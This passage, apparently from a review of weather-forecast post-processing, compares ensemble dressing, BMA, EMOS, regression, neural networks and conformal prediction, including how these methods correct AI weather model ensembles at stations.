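Dressing and EMOS differ most when the ensemble splits into groups. Suppose half the members forecast 4°C and half 12°C because they disagree about a cold front, and a kernel spread of 1.5°C is right for each group. A single Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the two-peaked dressed forecast has a standard deviation of 4.3°C and peaks at 8°C. It gives a 19% chance of a temperature between 7 and 9°C, whereas the dressed forecast gives 2%. If the dressed forecast is correct, its average ignorance is 0.36 lower, which corresponds to about 1.4 times as much density at the observed temperature.

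If the groups lie at 6 and 8°C instead, the two forecasts look almost the same and the gain falls to about 0.001. Separate kernels therefore help only when the groups are real and far apart compared with the kernel spread. Ten members drawn from a single Gaussian often form clumps by chance. A dressed forecast with narrow kernels reproduces these clumps, while a single Gaussian smooths them out.

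Such days are rare at short lead times, when members stay close together and most of the forecast's width comes from the kernels. This fits Bröcker and Smith's finding that affine kernel dressing beat a single Gaussian mainly at longer lead times.

### Toy atmosphere, reforecasts and rain

In 2006, Wilks tested a wide range of post-processing methods on the Lorenz-96 toy model of the atmosphere. According to Wilks and Hamill's summary, logistic regression, EMOS and ensemble dressing were the most promising. The comparison also showed that ensemble members tend to converge when each is regressed separately, which is a disadvantage of BMA at long lead times.

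Wilks and Hamill then compared the three methods on real weather, using the 15-member US reforecasts from January 1979 to February 2005 and observations from 19 US stations. They forecast daily minimum and maximum temperatures up to 14 days ahead, and averages over days 6 to 10 and days 8 to 14. They fitted each method to 1, 2, 5, 15 or 25 years of data from around the same calendar date and scored it on a year outside the training data.

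For daily temperature, dressing never had the best overall score. With 25 years of training data, logistic regression was slightly but consistently better than EMOS. With one year, ordinary regression with a constant error beat both, because their extra parameters overfitted. Training on long rather than short records added about one day of lead time, with little further gain beyond 15 years.

The next table shows the longer-range results as percentage improvement over climatology in the ranked probability score, which sums squared probability errors over several thresholds. The logistic regression here uses only the ensemble mean.

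| | Temperature, days 6–10 | Temperature, days 8–14 | Rain, days 6–10 | Rain, days 8–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 year:** logistic regression | 3.2 | −8.9 | −5.2 | −9.4 |
| EMOS | 7.9 | −1.4 | −15.2 | −14.9 |
| Dressing | 3.5 | 1.1 | −1.6 | −3.7 |
| **25 years:** logistic regression | 14.5 | 7.4 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| EMOS | 14.7 | 7.7 | −10.1 | −8.3 |
| Dressing | 6.7 | 5.9 | 1.5 | −0.6 |

Wilks and Hamill conclude that the length of the training data usually mattered more than the method. This holds for EMOS and logistic regression on temperature, where the methods differ by 0.2 or 0.3 points with 25 years of data and each gains 7 to 16 points from the longer record. Dressing is an exception at days 6 to 10, where it trails EMOS by 8 points with 25 years of data, more than EMOS gained from the longer record.

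Dressing was the safest choice with little data. After one year of training, it was the only one of the three methods with positive skill for temperature at days 8 to 14, and it did least badly on rain. A 91-day window contains only 13 separate weeks, so a weekly forecast has few independent training cases, and dressing estimates only a shift and a kernel spread from them. Having so few parameters also explains why dressing made poor use of 25 years of training data. At long range the ensemble mean strays too far from the climatological average, and a shift cannot pull it back as a regression slope can. Wilks and Hamill suggested correcting the members by regression before dressing them, which would resemble EMOS with a more flexible distribution shape.

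EMOS did badly on rain because its Gaussian allows negative amounts. That is a fault of the chosen distribution, and later versions replaced it.

Dressing sometimes had a better Brier score than logistic regression despite poor calibration. For rain on days 6 to 10 in the cool season, its probabilities ranged widely, while those of logistic regression stayed near the climatological values of one third and two thirds. The extra sharpness improved the score by more than the calibration errors worsened it. However, the two methods' scores were close, and it would be hard to prefer the dressed forecast under the usual aim of sharpness subject to calibration.

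Schmeits and Kok's study of Dutch rainfall also compared BMA with extended logistic regression. For the highest amount in the area, rather than the average, both extended logistic regression and their modified BMA improved significantly on the raw European Centre ensemble during the first five days, but did not differ significantly from each other. They leaned towards logistic regression because adding predictors to it is easy.

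Williams, Ferro and Kwasniok tested a flexible bias correction for forecasts of extremes. Forecasters can add it to either dressing or EMOS, so the improvement it brings is not a reason to prefer one method over the other.

### Wind gusts and the value of other predictors

All the methods in those tests learned mainly from forecasts of the quantity being predicted. A machine-learning model can also use forecasts of pressure, cloud, soil moisture and winds higher up. Schulz and Lerch measured how much this improves forecasts of wind gusts in Germany. They used a 20-member ensemble with a 2.8-kilometre grid, observations from 175 stations and lead times up to 21 hours. They trained the methods on data from December 2010 through 2015 and tested them on data from 2016. The advanced methods could use 61 weather variables.

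| | Other weather variables? | CRPS (m/s) | Coverage of 90.5% interval | Average width (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climatology | no | 1.72 | 91.6% | 10.7 |
| Raw ensemble | no | 1.33 | 47.9% | 2.9 |
| EMOS | no | 0.95 | 92.5% | 5.9 |
| Member-by-member | no | 0.97 | 90.8% | 6.1 |
| EMOS with automatic choice of predictors | yes | 0.88 | 91.0% | 5.2 |
| Quantile regression forest | yes | 0.87 | 91.4% | 5.4 |
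| Neural network, distribution parameters | yes | 0.84 | 91.5% | 5.1 |

Basic EMOS removed 0.38 of the raw ensemble's 1.33. Letting EMOS also choose among the other variables, still with linear formulas, removed another 0.07, and the network removed a further 0.04. Most of the improvement came from applying any reasonable correction, and most of the rest can come from better predictors in a linear model. The network's advantage was small but consistent. A network was the best method at 162 of the 175 stations, and the one in the table was significantly better than the three basic methods in more than 97% of combinations of station and lead time.

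The networks needed much more data. Each EMOS fit estimated four parameters from about 450 past cases at one station in one season, while the networks were trained on about 260,000 cases per lead time, pooled from all stations. A forecaster with 60 days of data from one station could still fit EMOS or dressing, but not such a network.

Schulz and Lerch did not test BMA or any other form of dressing. If BMA does about as well as EMOS, as they say, it would have scored close to 0.95. BMA might have had a small advantage because the ensemble combined four groups of members driven by different global models, and BMA can weight each group, but this is a guess. In Schulz and Lerch's initial experiments, using information about the groups made EMOS worse but substantially improved member-by-member post-processing. The improved version had six more parameters and took 35 days of computing time in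 total, compared with 19 minutes for EMOS.

Neural networks have a larger advantage when the forecast covers several places or hours together. *A Composite-Loss Graph Neural Network for the Multivariate Post-Processing* (2025) compares solar irradiance forecasts with those of a graph neural network, which shares information between neighbouring stations. EMOS fitted separately to each station and hour fell short of the network's score by 66%. Reordering the EMOS values with ensemble copula coupling cut the shortfall to 43%, and the Schaake shuffle cut it to 34%. About half of the shortfall therefore came from missing dependence between places and times, rather than from a wrong distribution at each place.

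Simpler models tend to do better on extremes. *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* (2025) reports that linear EMOS, or even climatology, typically outperforms neural networks on extreme wind speeds. Few training cases contain such winds, so a flexible model has little to learn from. In Schulz and Lerch's gust test, all the corrected forecasts still beat climatology for very strong gusts, but the forest and the boosted EMOS lost skill most clearly above 30 m/s.

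A sum of kernels can also use extra predictors. *Gradient-Boosted Mixture Regression Models for Postprocessing Ensemble Weather Forecasts* (2024) applies boosting, the technique used to choose the predictors for the EMOS version in the table, to a mixture of distributions.

### A shared benchmark

Results from different countries, variables and periods are hard to compare, so researchers built EUPPBench, a common data set for post-processing. *Graph Neural Networks and Spatial Information Learning for Post-Processing Ensemble Weather Forecasts* (2024) describes the data set, which pairs European Centre forecasts with station observations. It holds 4,180 reforecasts of 11 members each from 1997 to 2017, and 730 daily forecasts of 51 members each from 2017 and 2018.

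This design is a useful test for dressing because a method fitted to 11 members has to work with 51. A kernel based on the best member's error would be too wide for the larger ensemble. Wang and Bishop's equal-distance formula accounts for the number of members, so its kernel variance should stay the same if the two ensembles differ only in size.

Recent comparisons seldom include dressing or BMA. *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (2026) compares EMOS with three neural networks, including a graph network and a transformer, for temperature and wind speed at places without past observations. Neither local EMOS nor a kernel spread fitted separately at each station can be estimated at such places, because there are no past errors to learn from. The survey *Beyond Point Forecasts* still covers BMA but warns that fitting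 it over large areas and long periods can take a prohibitive amount of computing.

In 2026 we therefore still have to judge BMA by older comparisons with EMOS, which found the two about equal. Newer work has shown that adding predictors and pooling data improves on EMOS. There is no evidence in these studies that BMA has become worse, but no recent one shows it beating a strong rival.

### Ensembles from AI weather models

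AI weather models can produce large ensembles with little computing, and developers often train them on the CRPS, which should reward a correct spread. Their ensembles still need correction at weather stations, however. Kocsis and Baran compared the European Centre's physics-based ensemble with its AI ensemble, AIFS-CRPS, using 50 members of each. Both had strongly U-shaped rank histograms for wind speed and a worse CRPS than climatology at every lead time from 1 to 15 days.

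They fitted EMOS to each station on a sliding 60-day window, and quantile regression to groups of stations with similar wind climates and errors. After either correction, both the AI ensemble and the physics-based one beat climatology significantly up to day 11. Before correction, the AI ensemble's CRPS was about 4% worse than the physics-based one's. EMOS removed most of this gap, and between days 5 and 12 no significant difference remained. *Statistical post-processing of operational dual-resolution wind-speed ensemble forecasts* (2025) describes earlier work in which correction also significantly reduced the differences between configurations of ensembles that mix fine-grid and coarse-grid members. Much of the difference between two raw ensembles at a station is evidently error that a simple statistical method can remove.

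EMOS had a better CRPS than quantile regression up to day 7, but quantile regression gave flatter rank histograms and better forecasts of the lightest winds. Neither fully removed the underdispersion. The test period ran only from 13 September to 30 November 2025, so these results are weak evidence for other seasons.

For temperature, Nkuiate and colleagues applied EMOS to AIFS-CRPS and to the UK Met Office's global ensemble at British stations, and both improved by a similar amount. They also examined why blending models helps. For a weighted average of forecast distributions $F_i$,

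$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{CRPS}_i-\sum_{i<j}w_iw_j\int\big(F_i(z)-F_j(z)\big)^2dz .$$

The first sum is the average score of the separate forecasts, and the second lowers that score when the forecasts disagree. Two forecasts that each score 1.0, with an integral of 0.4 between them, score 0.9 when averaged equally. For forecasts two days ahead, this effect cut the CRPS by about 12% when the AI ensemble was combined with the Met Office's high-resolution ensemble, but by about 9% when it was combined with the European Centre's physics-based one. The smaller gain is plausible because AIFS-CRPS was trained on data that the European Centre's model had helped to produce. BMA's likelihood weights favour disagreement in a similar way.

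Gneiting and Ranjan's theorem implies that blending calibrated forecasts does not guarantee a calibrated result. In this study, a second EMOS correction after blending improved the scores further, mostly at short lead times. The main blending test gave one model a weight of 80% and the other 20%. The researchers used scores from the test period to choose which model got the larger weight, so the gains from blending may be slightly overstated.

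Intervals from other AI models are also unreliable. Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, checked temperature and rain forecasts for 2022 to 2024 from GenCast, AIFS-ENS and NeuralGCM, which combines equations of motion with learned components. In most cases the intervals contained the verification less often than they should have. Coverage was worse when the verification was above the 95th percentile of its local climate. EMOS generally improved the intervals, and *conformal prediction* improved them more.

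Conformal prediction adds a margin $c$ to both ends of the interval and updates it after each verification:

$$c\;\leftarrow\;c+\eta\,(m-\alpha),$$

where $m$ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, $\alpha$ is the intended share of misses and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. For a 90% interval and $\eta=0.2$°C, a miss widens each side by 0.18°C and a hit narrows it by 0.02°C. One miss balances nine hits, so the long-run coverage approaches 90% whatever the shape of the errors.

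The guarantee applies only to long-run average coverage. Intervals that are too wide on quiet days and too narrow on stormy ones could still satisfy it. Coverage of extreme rain improved only marginally. The margin does not correct bias, and Asch and colleagues had to run a separate update for every place, lead time and probability level. Dressing and EMOS each give every probability from one fit, but neither guarantees coverage if its assumptions fail.

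Some AI ensembles are too wide. According to *FourCastNet 3* (2025), GenCast mostly was, while the FourCastNet 3 ensemble had a spread-to-error ratio close to 1, falling below 1 between roughly one and eight days ahead. This is consistent with the undercoverage that Asch and colleagues found, since a global average can hide regions where an ensemble is too narrow. A correction for AI ensembles therefore needs a slope or scaling factor that can shrink them, as in EMOS, affine dressing and member-by-member adjustment.

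As Hamill warned, a U-shaped rank histogram does not prove that an ensemble needs more spread. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) revisits a simulated case in which the members' long-run standard deviation was twice that of the verification. Suppose the verification has variance 1, the members have variance 4, and each member has a correlation of 0.9 with the verification and with every other member. For a large ensemble, the members' variance around their mean is 0.4 and the mean squared error of the ensemble mean is 1.0, which produces a U shape. Variance matching would add a kernel variance of 0.6. Halving every member's departure from climatology instead reduces both the error and the ensemble variance to 0.1, so no kernel is needed. Dressing without the scaling would give a forecast variance of 1.0, ten times larger than necessary.

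Correcting an AI ensemble that is too narrow can improve it substantially. *Xaurora* (2026) reports that its raw ensemble was most underdispersive at short lead times, and that rescaling by variable, spatial scale and lead time improved the CRPS of temperature by up to 15%. A lack of past forecasts is a more basic obstacle. In *Improved rainfall forecasts in daily use over East Africa* (2025), the archive of GenCast forecasts was too short to train either of the two post-processing methods used for other models. Dressing might have been feasible there because it has only two or three parameters, but nobody tried it.

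Kocsis and Baran, Nkuiate and colleagues, and Asch and colleagues all used EMOS as their standard statistical correction, and none of them tested dressing or BMA. Raw AI ensembles have the same kinds of fault as physics-based ones, so older results suggest that dressing after a suitable scaling should correct them about as well as EMOS does.

### Which weather services use dressing?

Raftery (2009), in *Probabilistic Weather Forecasting via Bayesian Model Averaging and EMOS*, describes Probcast, a website that had offered BMA forecasts of temperature and rain for the Pacific Northwest since June 2004. Raftery calls it the first operational website with calibrated forecasts of full probability distributions.

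There is little evidence that national weather services use dressing or BMA today. Canada still used BMA in 2020, and it is unclear whether the US National Blend of Models still uses dressing for its rain forecasts.

The UK Met Office's operational system, IMPROVER, turns an ensemble into probabilities without using kernels. As Nkuiate and colleagues describe it, the system calculates the share of members above each threshold and averages these shares across models, with weights that depend on each model's skill at that lead time. The result is a weighted mixture like BMA's but with a kernel spread of zero, so any missing spread has to come from the mix of models or from a separate correction.

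Dressing has more recently been used in wind power forecasting, where the kernel represents the uncertainty in turning wind into power, which no weather ensemble contains. The members still represent the uncertainty about the wind. *Seamless short- to mid-term probabilistic wind power forecasting* (2025) converts each member's weather into a probabilistic forecast of power output, then centres a kernel on that forecast's median. The fit adjusts the kernel's spread at each lead time. Power cannot be negative, so a gamma kernel suits it better than a Gaussian. EMOS applied to the power ensemble could give a similar total width, but it would lose the separate groups of members on days when a front reaches the wind farm in only some of the forecasts.
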